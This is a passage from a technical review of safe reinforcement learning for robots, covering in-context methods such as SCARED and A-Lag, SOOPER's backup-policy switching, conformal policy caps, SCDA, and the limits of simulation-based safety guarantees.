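Moeini and colleagues prove that if this process settles, it settles on an optimal policy. Once $\lambda$ stops changing, the worst episode must be exactly on budget, or below it with $\lambda$ at zero. Every episode is then within budget, so the policy incurs no penalty. Other policies that stay within budget also incur none, so the maximisation step would have chosen any that earned more reward. They also prove that the process can settle on any optimal policy, provided that suitable Lagrange multipliers for the cost constraints exist in the original problem.

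Moeini and colleagues don't prove that training converges to such a point. The theorem also assumes that each step finds the best policy exactly, which a neural network may not do. Most importantly, the theorem covers only the task on which the policy is optimised, so it gives no guarantee for the live task, which plays no part in training.

In practice, training compares the budget with the actual cost of each recorded episode, not with an expected cost. An episode that exceeds the budget through bad luck therefore counts against the policy, which makes training somewhat stricter than the formula.

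#### The remaining budget as an input

SCARED also gives the policy its remaining cost budget as an input. Training draws a new budget for each simulated task and subtracts each cost as it occurs, so an agent that starts with 10 and hits three obstacles at a cost of 1 each then receives 7 as input. In deployment, the user can make the same network more or less cautious by changing the starting budget. This input also lets the agent react to costs within an episode, even its first episode.

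### Results inside and outside the training range

The tests use five simulated environments, which differ in how far the test tasks are from the training tasks.

In SafeDarkRoom, the agent starts in the middle of a 9-by-9 grid and can observe only its own position. Reaching a hidden goal earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Stepping on any of 25 hidden obstacles brings a penalty of 1. The agent gets 50 episodes of up to 30 steps each. In the Point and Car tasks, simulated robots move through a continuous arena without the range sensors that would detect the goal or obstacles. In all three environments, goals and obstacles cluster near the centre during training and near the edges during testing.

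Moeini and colleagues describe these tests as outside the training distribution, and show that the training and test layouts would separate completely if the clustering were infinitely strong. The clustering they used is much weaker. By their formula, a corner cell in a training grid has about a tenth of the weight of a cell next to the centre, so the agent trains on some obstacles in the corners. The tests greatly change how often the agent meets each kind of layout, but it could have met any of these layouts in training.

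SCARED's reward rose and its cost fell over successive episodes in all three environments. Safe AD showed the same pattern in SafeDarkRoom, but more slowly and weakly. In the Point and Car tasks, its reward rose but its cost did not fall. The two methods that update parameters, MAML with a penalty for cost and SafeMeta (Xu and Zhu's constrained update), did not learn to behave safely.

Each HalfCheetah and Ant task has its own speed limit, hidden from the robot, and exceeding it incurs a cost. The test limits are new but come from the same interval as the training limits. SCARED again improved on both reward and cost. Safe AD's cost on Ant rose over successive episodes while its reward fell. SafeMeta earned more reward in these two environments but did not reduce its violations.

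SCARED was also the only method that responded properly to the budget. A larger budget consistently led to more reward. Nearly all episodes stayed within the budget, and the cost of the worst episode stayed close to it.

Moeini and colleagues conclude that updating parameters is not enough to control safety without a record that spans episodes. Their comparison is better evidence for keeping such a record than for keeping parameters fixed. MAML and SafeMeta carry information between episodes only in their weights, so they would have to store a map of hidden obstacles using a few gradient steps. An agent with both a record and parameter updates might do better than an agent with only one of them, but the experiments do not include such an agent.

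### Checking each action against the remaining budget

SCARED learns how to react to a shrinking budget, but nothing forces it to. Its policy can still choose an action that is likely to cost more than the agent has left. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, added an explicit check in May 2026. Four safety critics, trained in simulation and then fixed, read the record and predict the remaining cost of the episode if the agent takes action $a$. The shield uses the highest of the four predictions, $\hat Q(a)$, and multiplies the action's probability by

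$$\exp\big(-\max\{0,\; \hat Q(a) - B\}\big),$$

where $B$ is the remaining budget. It then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

If $B$ is 3, an action with a predicted cost of 2 keeps its full weight, and one with a predicted cost of 5 keeps about 14%. If the policy was equally likely to take either action, the shield lowers the chance of the second from 50% to 12%. For robots with continuous controls, the shield draws eight candidate actions from the policy and chooses among them.

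The agent can therefore still exceed its cost budget, because the shield makes high-cost actions less likely but does not forbid them. The deployed version also enlarges the remaining budget by a quarter or a half before the comparison. It aims to keep only the average cost across episodes within budget, which is weaker than SCARED's limit on every episode. The accompanying theorem bounds how much the margin can shrink in one step, based on the errors of the critic and of a model that predicts the next state. Kwon and colleagues state that the theorem does not guarantee safety over a whole deployment.

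In SafeDarkRoom, the shielded agent had a higher mean reward than SCARED (0.90 versus 0.62) and a lower mean cost (0.87 versus 1.66). On Ant, its reward was also higher (324 versus 248) and its cost lower (0.34 versus 1.34). On HalfCheetah, its cost was lower (0.35 versus 1.84), but so was its reward (154 versus 253). The model's predictions were least accurate on HalfCheetah, where none of the candidate actions passed the check in about a fifth of decisions.

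The shielded agent adds a shield to SCARED and also trains the network to predict what will happen next. In SafeDarkRoom, a version with this extra training but no shield had a reward of 0.81 and a cost of 2.00, so most of the gain in reward came from the training, and the fall in cost came from the shield.

On the Point and Car tasks, the shielded agent had a higher cost than SCARED at first. Its cost fell below SCARED's in the third episode on Point and the second on Car, and from then on averaged 25% and 20% lower, respectively. The shield was therefore the worse option on these two tasks for a designer mainly worried about the first live attempts.

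### A teacher that searches and a multiplier that adjusts in deployment

In November 2026, Kwon, Moeini and colleagues revisited Safe AD in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*. They suspected that its problems came partly from the histories it learned from. These show a policy improving under one fixed cost limit, but not how to search for a hidden goal at low cost or what to do when little of the cost budget is left.

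Their replacement is a hand-designed program called the teacher, which uses only the information that the network will have. It searches until an event reveals something about the hidden task, then switches to an expert policy that uses what it has found. In the grid, the event is the first reward, which shows where the goal is. While searching, the teacher tries an unexplored move with a probability that falls from 100% with a full budget to 10% with none, and it never repeats a move that had a cost. After waiting twice in a row, it must try something new even if it has no budget left.

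Kwon and colleagues collected half of the histories with a starting budget that varied between histories, and half with a starting budget that was always the largest. Training Safe AD on the varied half rather than the fixed half raised its final reward in every environment. In the grid, it also lowered the mean cost by about 0.8.

#### One step of the multiplier

The other addition, A-Lag, adjusts the trained policy in deployment. An extra output of the network predicts the immediate cost $\hat c(a)$ of each action, and A-Lag changes the policy to

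$$\pi_\lambda(a) \;\propto\; \pi_\theta(a \mid s, H)\, e^{-\lambda \hat c(a)}.$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ starts at zero. After each episode it becomes

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \lambda_k + \eta\,\frac{G_c(\tau_k) - B_0}{B_{\max}},$$

kept between zero and an upper limit that the designers set on training tasks. Here $B_0$ is the budget for each episode and $B_{\max}$ is the largest budget used in that environment.

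Suppose the budget is 10, the scale $B_{\max}$ is 50 and the first episode costs 30. The multiplier $\lambda$ rises by $(30-10)/50 = 0.4$ times the step size. In the car task the step size is 10, so $\lambda$ goes from 0 to 4. If one action's predicted cost is 0.5 higher than another's, its odds against the other then fall to about 14% of what they were. If the next episode costs only 5, $\lambda$ drops to 3.

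If the record stays fixed, a larger $\lambda$ cannot raise the average predicted cost of the next action. The real cost of the episode can still rise, because different actions lead to different situations. The prediction also covers only one step. A car speeding towards a wall incurs no cost until it hits the wall, so the predicted cost can stay low until it is too late to brake.

#### Lower average cost, with exceptions

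Both methods in this comparison learned from the new teacher's histories. The hidden-obstacle tasks again used layouts clustered near the edges, while the speed tasks used new limits within the training range. Each entry lists the Safe AD result first and the A-Lag result second, both averaged over three training runs.

| Environment | Final reward | Mean cost per episode | Episodes over budget | Mean excess per episode |
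|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 0.89 → 0.83 | 3.85 → 3.45 | 22.9% → 18.0% | 0.60 → 0.39 |
| Point | 0.173 → 0.164 | 10.0 → 9.7 | 13.9% → 13.7% | 4.20 → 3.88 |
| Car | 0.49 → 0.46 | 14.8 → 11.8 | 20.7% → 16.4% | 5.84 → 3.99 |
| HalfCheetah | 207 → 219 | 3.70 → 3.59 | 12.3% → 15.8% | 2.46 → 1.99 |
| Ant | 351 → 286 | 5.55 → 4.08 | 35.6% → 18.4% | 2.17 → 2.23 |

A-Lag had a lower mean cost than Safe AD in all five environments and a lower final reward in four. Mean cost alone is not enough to compare their safety, as the last two columns show. On Ant, A-Lag went over budget about half as often as Safe AD, but by about 12 units each time instead of 6, so the mean excess hardly changed. On HalfCheetah, it went over more often but by less.

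The evidence for the multiplier itself is weaker than it looks in the table. Kwon and colleagues also ran A-Lag with $\lambda$ held at zero. Compared with that version, the multiplier made overruns less frequent in every environment, though hardly at all on Point. On Ant it raised the mean cost from 3.54 to 4.08, so A-Lag's advantage over Safe AD there came from chance differences in training. The result also depends on the teacher's histories. Across 25 combinations of environment and expert quality, A-Lag had the lower mean cost in only 16.

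Overruns were common even though the teacher was designed with the budget in mind. In the grid, about 5% of the teacher's episodes went over budget on the training tasks, compared with 23% for Safe AD on the test tasks. In the car task, a third of the episodes with the weaker of two experts went over budget, so the histories were a poor example. The experiments did not include SCARED, so they do not show which approach is safer.

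### First violations and repeated ones

An agent can use the record of its past attempts to avoid repeating mistakes, but it needs another source of information to avoid mistakes it has not yet made.

In SafeDarkRoom, the agent cannot detect an obstacle until it steps on one. If the 25 obstacles were spread evenly, a four-step walk from the centre to the edge would hit at least one about 78% of the time. From simulated training, the agent can learn where obstacles tend to be, but not where they are in a new grid. In these tests that knowledge is misleading, because the obstacles cluster near the centre in training and near the edges in testing. The agent could avoid every obstacle by standing still, but then it would never find the goal. The teacher for the navigation tasks also steers around a hazard only after receiving a cost signal there.

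The speed tasks are different, because the agent could avoid the first violation and still run. All the limits come from a known range, so a robot that stayed below the lowest would be safe in every task, though it would earn less reward. The teacher instead starts slowly and raises its speed every 25 steps, as long as its budget allows, until it breaks the limit. With a hidden limit of 2.2 metres a second, a HalfCheetah teacher might try 1.0, 1.5, 2.0 and then 2.5, which is too fast, so it drops back to 2.0. If it has enough budget in the next episode, it tries 2.25, which breaks the limit again. Once it knows a speed that is slightly too fast, it may run at that speed deliberately while its budget allows. A network trained on these histories learns to use violations to measure the limit and to accept them when they fit within its budget.

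Whether this counts as unsafe depends on whether the agent may use its budget on purpose. If only going over budget counts as a violation, an agent can avoid even its first violation. SCARED trains for this directly, since an overrun in the first episode raises its multiplier as much as an overrun in any later episode. Its results suggest that this mostly worked, because even the worst episode usually stayed close to the budget.

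A-Lag's multiplier $\lambda$ is zero during the first episode, so the agent relies on the trained policy, which receives the remaining budget and the record so far. The explicit correction begins in the second episode, and only if the first went over budget. A-Lag's overruns became less frequent and smaller after the first episode in every environment. But $\lambda$ returns to zero at the start of each deployment, so a robot moved to a new building has to go over budget again before the correction takes effect.

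A designer could instead carry some caution over from simulation by starting with a positive multiplier. Kwon and colleagues tested a similar approach, a constant multiplier chosen on training tasks. On Ant, where the chosen value was fairly high, the constant multiplier gave slightly fewer overruns than the adjusting one (17.4% against 18.4%) and a lower mean cost, but about 4% less reward. The adjusting multiplier had fewer overruns in the grid, car and HalfCheetah tasks, but the constant was small there, so these tests provide little evidence about what stronger initial caution would achieve.

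An agent can start repeating its mistakes again if the deployment runs longer than its record covers. The shielded agents for Point and Car trained with records of about 20 episodes. When Kwon and colleagues ran them for 100 episodes, keeping only the most recent part of the record, the cost on Point rose from 1.7 in episode 20 to 11.5 in episode 100, while the reward fell by almost half. On Car, the reward fell from 0.91 to about 0.05. This may be because the early collisions drop out of the record, so the agent loses its evidence of where the obstacles are.

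Longer records need more memory and longer training. *Provable Transformer Context Compression for In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Mo and colleagues, 2026) shows that a compressed record can sometimes be enough. In one test, the compressed record was 89% smaller than the statistics a standard method would keep, with an error of about 0.01. But the paper is about estimating how much reward a policy will earn. A safe agent would also have to keep a record of rare events, such as a single collision fifty episodes ago.

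## Falling back on the pretrained policy while learning on the real system

An agent can start repeating its early collisions once its record no longer covers them, and an agent that updates its parameters can lose the caution it learned in simulation. Keeping an unchanged copy of the pretrained policy, called a backup policy, guards against both. The agent learns a less cautious policy on the real system, and the backup policy takes over whenever the next action might exceed the safety budget. MESA's recovery policy, by contrast, keeps learning during deployment.

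A backup has to take over early enough. If a car is one metre from a tyre at full speed, even the most cautious policy will hit it. So before each bold action, the agent has to predict what would happen if the backup took over straight afterwards.

### The switching rule in SOOPER

SOOPER, the method that Wendl and colleagues tested on their race car, makes this prediction with a model of the environment that it learns from live data. For each state $s$ and action $a$, the model predicts the next state and gives an uncertainty $\sigma_n(s,a)$, where $n$ is the episode number. In practice, the model is a group of neural networks, and the uncertainty is the spread of their predictions. The initial model can come from recorded data, or from a simulator with an allowance for the simulator's error.

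Ideally the agent would find the most dangerous environment that still fits its data and compute the backup's cost there. That is too hard to compute, so SOOPER uses the model's average prediction and adds a penalty for uncertainty:

$$Q_n(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k \big(c_k + \lambda\,\|\sigma_n(s_k,a_k)\|\big)\Big].$$

If $\lambda$ is large enough, $Q_n$ is at least as high as the true expected cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and letting the backup choose every later action. SPiDR penalises disagreement between simulators in a similar way, but SOOPER's penalty shrinks as data from the real system improves the model.

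At step $t$, the learned policy proposes an action $a_t$. The agent takes it only if

$$C_t + \gamma^t\, Q_n(s_t,a_t) < d,$$

where $C_t$ is the discounted cost so far in the episode and $d$ is the budget. Otherwise the backup takes over until the episode ends.

Suppose the budget is 25, the agent has spent 12, and the pessimistic estimate of the remaining discounted cost is 15. The total is 27, which exceeds the budget, so the backup takes over. Of those 15 units, 9 are predicted cost and 6 are the penalty for uncertainty. If further driving reduces the penalty to 2, the total falls to 23, and the agent can take the same action in a later episode.

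The agent never takes the proposed action, so the total of 27 is not a forecast for the episode in which the switch happens. The agent took the previous action only because the backup could take over straight afterwards and stay within 25 on average, and the backup now does so. Wendl and colleagues prove safety by repeating this argument at each step. The first step has no previous action, so the proof assumes that the backup is feasible from the start.

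The rule also addresses the earlier problem that a starting policy may be unsafe in states it would never reach on its own. The agent estimates the backup's cost from the states the bold policy is about to reach, so if the backup would do badly there, the estimate is high and the agent switches sooner. The estimate may be least accurate in such states because the agent has little data about them, but the penalty for uncertainty is also larger there.

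### Learning to avoid the switch

Switching to a backup policy can make learning harder. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that after an abrupt switch, the executed action no longer depends on the action the learned policy proposed. A slightly unsafe proposal and a very unsafe one lead to the same safe action and the same result, so the agent gets little information about how to change its policy to avoid the next switch.

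SOOPER avoids this by training the new policy on episodes simulated with the learned model. A simulated episode ends when the backup would take over, and the agent receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward the backup would earn from there. Suppose a simulated car has earned 5 when it triggers the switch, and the pessimistic estimate for the backup is 3. Ignoring discounting, that episode is worth 8. A route that earns 10 without triggering the switch is better, so training favours it. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can do this training without a separate safety constraint.

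During this training, the agent also earns a bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain. The backup often takes over because of this uncertainty, so data from these states can make more actions available. The bonus affects only what the policy proposes, and on the real system each proposal still has to pass the switching rule.

Wendl and colleagues tested a version in which simulated episodes continued after the agent switched to the backup policy. Costs remained high in a cart-pole task and a simulated race-car task. When episodes ended at the switch instead, costs fell and the agent relied on the backup less and less.

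Cao and colleagues replace the abrupt switch with a gradual blend. Their method, AutoSafe, executes

$$\tilde a = (1-w)\,a_{\text{learned}} + w\,a_{\text{safe}},$$

where the weight $w$ rises from 0 to 1 as the danger increases. With $w = 0.5$, the action is halfway between the two proposals, and the variance of the learned policy's random exploration falls to a quarter. The learned policy still influences the result, so it continues to receive a useful learning signal. Cao and colleagues report strong safety in simulated control tasks, and they also trained a physical cart-pole system this way.

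Blending works best when safety improves steadily from the learned action to the safe one. Cao and colleagues use this approximation to derive the weight, but it can fail when there are obstacles. If the learned policy steers left around a tyre and the safe policy steers right, an equal blend drives straight into the tyre.

### What the theorems guarantee

The safety theorem for SOOPER states that, with high probability, the expected discounted cost stays within budget in every episode. The theorem covers every policy used during learning, but it limits only the average cost, so a single run can still exceed the budget.

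The penalty that the theorem requires is very large:

$$\lambda = \bar C\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{(1+\sqrt{d_S})\,b}{\sigma_\omega}.$$

Here $d_S$ is the number of variables that describe the state, $b$ sets the width of the model's confidence intervals, $\sigma_\omega$ is the standard deviation of the noise in the environment, and $\bar C$ is an upper bound on the cost of one step. With six variables, $b = 2$, $\sigma_\omega = 0.1$, $\bar C = 1$ and a discount factor of 0.99, $\lambda$ is about 6,800. An uncertainty of 0.001 at every step would add about 680 to the cost estimate, so with a budget of 25 the backup would take over immediately. Wendl and colleagues tried several values of $\lambda$ in the cart-pole task and found that higher values made the agent more reliably safe but reduced its reward.

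Their other theorem bounds the total regret over $N$ episodes by a quantity of order

$$\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt{N},$$

where $\Gamma$ measures how much there is to learn about the dynamics from that many episodes. If $\Gamma$ stayed constant, the bound on average regret per episode would be ten times smaller after 400 episodes than after 4. But $\Gamma$ grows with $N$. Ignoring logarithms, the bound shows that average regret falls to zero only if $\Gamma$ grows more slowly than the seventh root of $N$. That holds for very smooth dynamics but not necessarily for rougher ones.

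Many earlier methods explore without regard to reward until they know enough about the environment to start optimising. Their guarantees allow arbitrarily poor performance until then. SOOPER's regret bound counts the reward lost in every episode, including the early ones.

The regret theorem also assumes that, from every state, the backup's expected cost is no higher than that of the best feasible policy. If this is false, SOOPER converges to the best policy that always leaves the backup enough budget to finish the episode. Suppose the best policy would incur 2 more units of cost getting past the tyres, but the backup would incur 10. The agent must then have at least 10 units of budget left as it approaches them, which may rule out the best route. So a backup that incurs more cost than necessary can lower the final reward even when it keeps the agent safe.

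### Tests in simulation

Wendl and colleagues trained starting policies under one set of dynamics and continued learning under another. Their five simulated tasks included swinging up a pole on a cart, walking and driving the race car. In the cart-pole and walking tasks, they changed properties such as the pole's length and the motors' strength. For the race car, the pretraining simulator left out the forces between the tyres and the ground.

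The researchers compared SOOPER with three other methods: CRPO, a Lagrangian method, and SAILR, an earlier method that also uses a backup. All four started from the same pretrained policy for each task. The researchers recorded the highest average cost at any point in training, estimated from batches of 128 episodes, and repeated each experiment with five random seeds. Only SOOPER stayed within the cost limit in every task. When other methods also stayed within the limit, SOOPER earned about as much reward as they did, or more.

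Starting from a safe policy therefore protected the agent only while it stayed close to that policy. CRPO and the Lagrangian method correct a policy only after its estimated cost has exceeded the limit. In Ni and Kamgarpour's grid environment, four methods that started from the same safe policy all stayed within the cost limit, but each was designed to restrict the risk of its updates from the beginning.

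SAILR's results show that a backup must also take over at the right time. Wendl and colleagues also combined SOOPER's switching rule with CRPO. This version learned safely, but more slowly than SOOPER and with less reward. The switching rule can therefore keep the agent safe even when a different algorithm proposes the actions.

Besides supplying a backup, pretraining helped agents learn the new task. In one navigation task, the researchers halved the radius of the goal, which made it harder to find. SOOPER started from a policy trained on the larger goal and learned quickly. Another agent started from the same policy but used simple braking as its backup. It also stayed safe, but learned more slowly. Agents that learned their new policy from scratch did not succeed within 200 episodes, even when they had the pretrained policy as a backup.

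Other tests varied the source of the starting policy and the conditions:

- **Recorded data.** The researchers trained a cautious policy on 2 million recorded steps from a navigation task. SOOPER improved on it without exceeding the limit and did better than the other methods.
- **Camera images.** In a cart-pole task, the agent saw only three consecutive 64-by-64 greyscale images. It stayed within the limit and came close to the best possible reward.
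- **Disturbed actions.** The theory assumes that random noise is added to the next state and follows a normal distribution. The researchers instead added uniform noise of up to 0.25 to actions that ranged from −1 to 1. SOOPER still stayed within its limits, although the starting policies had trained without this noise.

None of these starting policies was meta-trained in the strict sense. For the tests with changed dynamics, Wendl and colleagues used SPiDR, which does not prepare a policy to adapt. The policy learned from recorded data did not need varied simulators. A meta-trained policy that is feasible in every simulated task could serve as the backup, but they did not test one. A backup that adapts would make the cost estimate harder to compute, because the agent would have to predict how the backup's behaviour would change.

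### The physical race car

In the hardware test, the race car received commands 60 times a second as it drove to its goal behind the three tyres. Delays in the controls and the motion-capture system made the task harder. The starting policy came from a simulator based on the car's physics, and learning continued on the real floor.

Across five random seeds, the trained car earned about twice the reward of its starting policy, and its average cost stayed within the limit throughout learning. The researchers measured the cost after each round of learning, which gives stronger evidence about live exploration than testing only the final policy. The published curves show means and standard errors, so an individual run could still have exceeded the limit. The results cover only SOOPER, so they do not show how often another method would have exceeded the limit on the same car.

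The researchers repeated the test with a starting policy trained on 25,000 steps (roughly ten minutes) of real driving. SOOPER again improved the policy while staying within the limit. But the policy trained in simulation had collected that data, so this version still depended on simulation for its first real drives.

### When the premises fail

**The backup must be safe under the real dynamics.** Suppose the budget is 25 but the backup has an expected cost of 30 on the real floor. An accurate model would predict this before the car moved, and the rule would switch to the backup at the first step. The average cost per episode would then be 30. More data would not help, because the agent has nothing safer to switch to.

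**The model's uncertainty must be calibrated.** Suppose that, in the example where the agent has incurred 12 units of cost, it estimates the remaining cost at 10 when it is really 15. The agent calculates a total of 22 and takes an action that brings the expected cost of the episode to 27. This can happen if all the networks make the same mistake. The proof assumes that the true dynamics lie within the model's confidence intervals with high probability. Wendl and colleagues report that the spread between networks gave reliable uncertainty estimates in their experiments, but this may not hold for other tasks.

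**Episodes must end in a reset.** Once the backup takes over, it stays in control until the episode ends, so without a reset the new policy would never act again. A reset also restores the budget and returns the car to a starting position from which the backup is known to be safe. Wendl and colleagues name learning without resets as an open problem. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *Who Improves the Robot?* that resetting a physical system is expensive and that many interactions risk irreversible harm. A person can carry a small car back to its starting line, but a delivery robot working in a city has no fixed starting position.

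### Limiting how much more often the agent takes an action

SOOPER lets the new policy act freely until the budget is at risk. An agent can instead limit how far the new policy departs from a trusted one. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, do this without a model of the environment. Given a safe policy $\pi_0$ and an optimised policy $\pi_1$, they use

$$\pi^{(\beta)}(a \mid x) \;\propto\; \min\big\{\pi_1(a \mid x),\; \beta\,\pi_0(a \mid x)\big\},$$

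where $x$ is the situation the agent faces and $\beta$ is a cap. The agent then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

For example, suppose a safe driving policy brakes late 1% of the time and an optimised policy brakes late 80% of the time. With a cap of 10, late braking gets a weight of 0.1 and early braking stays at 0.2, so the combined policy brakes late a third of the time. With a cap of 0.2, the combined policy is almost identical to the safe one, and with a cap of 80 it matches the optimised one.

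The agent chooses the cap from data that the safe policy has already collected:

1. It records what the safe policy did in each situation and whether the action broke a safety constraint.
2. For a small cap, it reweights each record by how much more or less often the combined policy would take that action.
3. It adds one imaginary record with the worst possible outcome and a cautiously high weight.
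4. If the weighted average harm is within the user's tolerance $\alpha$, it tries a larger cap. It stops at the first cap that fails and uses the one before it.

If there are 99 equally weighted records, nine of them violations, the imaginary record raises the estimated risk from about 9.1% to 10%.

The agent uses the same data to estimate the risk and to choose the cap, so it may favour a cap whose risk looks low by luck. The theorem allows for this. If harm ranges from 0 to $B$, the expected harm is at most

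$$\alpha + \max(\alpha,\, B-\alpha)\,\epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ measures how much, in relative terms, the chosen cap would change if one record were different. With $\alpha = 0.2$, $B = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.05$, the limit is 0.24. The theorem assumes exact weights, which are too expensive to compute over many rounds of learning, so the practical version approximates them.

#### Language and biomolecular tests

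The medical question-answering test used a related method that sets a threshold for each claim in an answer instead of capping a policy. The method removed claims that seemed unreliable from a language model's answers. It kept the share of false claims among the remaining ones at or below each target, and it retained at least as many true claims as the alternatives did, often many more.

Prinster and colleagues tested the cap on a synthetic problem that imitates the design of biological molecules. Over successive rounds, they trained a small language model to propose better sequences of 32 symbols. Some of the sequences it proposed were infeasible, and without a cap, their share quickly rose above 80%. The cap kept this share at the level the user chose, while the quality of the sequences still improved. When the chosen level was above 60%, the capped model did slightly better than the uncapped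 one, probably because it wasted fewer trials on infeasible sequences.

A tolerance of 60% makes sense when a failure only wastes a trial, but not when it damages a robot. Still, the test shows that a safety limit can speed up learning when unsafe actions teach the agent little. In a separate test, where a model chose which data to learn from, a limit with a 20% tolerance kept violations at the target and sometimes also lowered the model's final error.

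Applying the method to a robot that acts over many steps would be difficult. The guarantee requires the distribution of situations to stay stable, but a new driving policy changes the situations that a car encounters. Treating a whole episode as a single action would avoid this, but the differences between the policies would multiply across steps. If the new policy is 5% more likely to choose each action in a 250-step episode, that episode becomes about 200,000 times more likely, so a few records would dominate the risk estimate.

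The safe policy's risk must also be within the tolerance in the real environment. Records from a simulator are enough to establish this only if the simulator represents that environment accurately. Otherwise, the agent has to run the safe policy there for a while before it can try anything riskier.

### Penalising changes to the pretrained policy

Josifovski, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, keep a robot's policy close to the pretrained one by penalising changes to its parameters. Their method, SCDA, adds

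$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \tilde\theta_i)^2$$

to the training loss. Here $\tilde\theta_i$ is a parameter's value after simulated training, and $F_i$ measures how strongly that parameter affected the robot's choice of actions in simulation. If one parameter is 100 times as important as another, the same change to it costs 100 times as much. The robot can therefore adjust less important parameters to suit the real system while keeping most of what it learned in simulation.

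SCDA also learns to predict cost. The update lowers cost when the estimate is clearly above the limit and raises reward when it is clearly below. In between, the update combines both aims and removes the parts that conflict.

The main experiment used a KUKA industrial arm that had to reach for a target and hold its position. An episode ended with a cost if a joint reached its rotation limit. After training in varied simulations, the arm adapted to four targets in turn, with 100 episodes for each. The researchers set the cost limit for adaptation at a tenth of the limit used in simulation.

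The pretrained policy already reached the joint limits for some targets. Further training on reward alone made this worse, because the arm learned to move faster, overshot the target and hit its joint limits, and it did not recover. Versions that also trained on cost stayed within the original cost limit on average and moved towards the stricter one, mostly by slowing down or keeping further from difficult targets. As with SOOPER, safety after the start depended on the rule for updating the policy.

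The penalty on parameter changes mainly preserved general skill. Without it, the arm adapted faster to each target but did worse on the other targets. When reward and cost were combined, SCDA was the only version that improved on the pretrained policy across all four targets.

In a harder task, the arm had to grasp a 5-centimetre box on a stand without colliding with anything. After 100 episodes of adaptation on the real arm, grasping success rose from 20% to 60%, and the adapted policy had no collisions in the tests. These figures are averages over only five seeds, and they don't count any collisions during adaptation.

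SCDA does not guarantee that every policy it produces during learning is safe. Staying close to the pretrained policy helps only where that policy is safe, and where it was unsafe, the penalty slowed the arm's progress towards safer behaviour. Josifovski and colleagues also assume that real conditions stay within the range covered in simulation, and SCDA cannot detect when conditions fall outside that range.

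## When the live environment lies outside the simulated range

Most guarantees so far share SCDA's assumption that real conditions stay within the simulated range. Ni and Kamgarpour assume that the live task comes from the same distribution as the training tasks. They note that designers often draw properties such as friction and joint damping from bounded intervals. A value outside the interval has probability zero, so a guarantee that holds with 93% probability over that distribution does not cover such a value. The covering number likewise counts only tasks the simulator can generate.

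Few experiments test agents outside the simulated range. The tests of PEARL+ and SCARED stayed within it. CARL failed when the poles were much longer than any in training.

### Three ways the simulator can be wrong

**The dynamics lie outside the sampled range.** When the car brakes from 4 metres a second, 2 metres from a wall, it stops with at least 0.6 metres to spare on every simulated floor, because the friction coefficient is always 0.6 or more. On a wet floor with a coefficient of 0.3, it needs 2.7 metres to stop, so it hits the wall at about 2 metres a second. The car could detect the difference in time by braking firmly at low speed, because its tyres would slip, whereas they would grip on every simulated floor. But it would still need a safe policy, and if the library method discarded every stored policy, the car would have only the shared safe policy, which here drives it into the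 wall.

**The simulator leaves out a hazard.** Suppose a delivery robot trains in simulated buildings where every floor is level, then enters a real building with a staircase going down. Its forward sensors detect obstacles, so the open stairwell looks like free space. Training with a wider range of friction would not have helped, and neither would SPiDR's penalty for disagreement among the simulators, because they all predict more floor ahead. Zhou and colleagues argue that only the real world shows how a robot's actions turn out, but in this case the robot may get no evidence of the hazard until it falls.

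**The cost signal misses the harm.** Suppose the robot incurs a cost of 1 whenever its bumper registers contact. If a wheel catches a dog's lead below the bumper, the recorded cost is zero. Ni and Kamgarpour's agent compares its average live cost with a prediction. Here the two would match, so the agent would run the harmful policy more often. More data of the same kind would only make it more confident, so someone who can see the harm has to correct the signal.

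### What a few test tasks can show

A designer can look for such failures by testing the agent in several real places before deployment. If the agent fails in a fraction $p$ of all possible tasks, it passes $n$ independent tests with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after $n$ tests without a failure:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

If an agent has no failures, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 26% after 10 tasks, 10% after 30, and 1% after 300. A single failure in 30 tasks raises the bound to about 15%. Ni and Kamgarpour's grid experiment had ten test tasks, so even a perfect record would be compatible with an agent that is unsafe in a quarter of tasks.

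More runs in the same place do not lower the bound, because a hundred runs on one carpet count as one task. The tests also have to be a random sample of the places where the agent will work. If all 30 test buildings have one storey, the result is little evidence of how the agent will behave on stairs. And if the designer fixes a failure and then repeats the same 30 tests, the bound no longer holds, because the tests have influenced the policy.

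### Exploring only where the agent can return

Testing cannot rule out rare hazards, so the agent may have to explore without reliably knowing what is dangerous. One approach is to limit it to actions it can undo. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) take this approach in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* and drop the usual assumption that every mistake is recoverable (ergodicity).

Their agent has a belief $\beta$, which gives a probability to each possible environment. It explores with a policy $\pi_o$ until someone recalls it at a random time $T$, when it is in state $S_T$. The policy is $\delta$-safe if there is a return policy $\pi_r$ such that

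$$\mathbb{E}_{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_o}\big[\mathbb{P}_{\pi_r}(\text{reach home from } S_T)\big] \ge \delta.$$

The agent has to use the same return policy for every environment it considers possible. Suppose a rover can descend into a valley with one way out, which is equally likely to be north or south, and going the wrong way ends in a pit. A way home certainly exists, but the rover has only a 50% chance of choosing it.

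Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether any $\delta$-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so a fast method for every case would also solve a large class of notoriously hard problems. Their proof starts from one of these, 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether a formula's variables can be set to true or false so that every clause holds. A clause holds if at least one of its three terms is true. They build an environment in which the way home has one stage per clause, and each stage has three doors, one per term. A door opens only if its term is true, and the agent considers every assignment of truth values equally likely, so it has some chance of getting home if and only if the formula has a solution.

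Their practical algorithm replaces the uncertain environment with its average and subtracts a penalty wherever the result of an action is uncertain. This never overestimates the chance of returning, so every policy that passes the safety check is safe, although some safe policies fail it.

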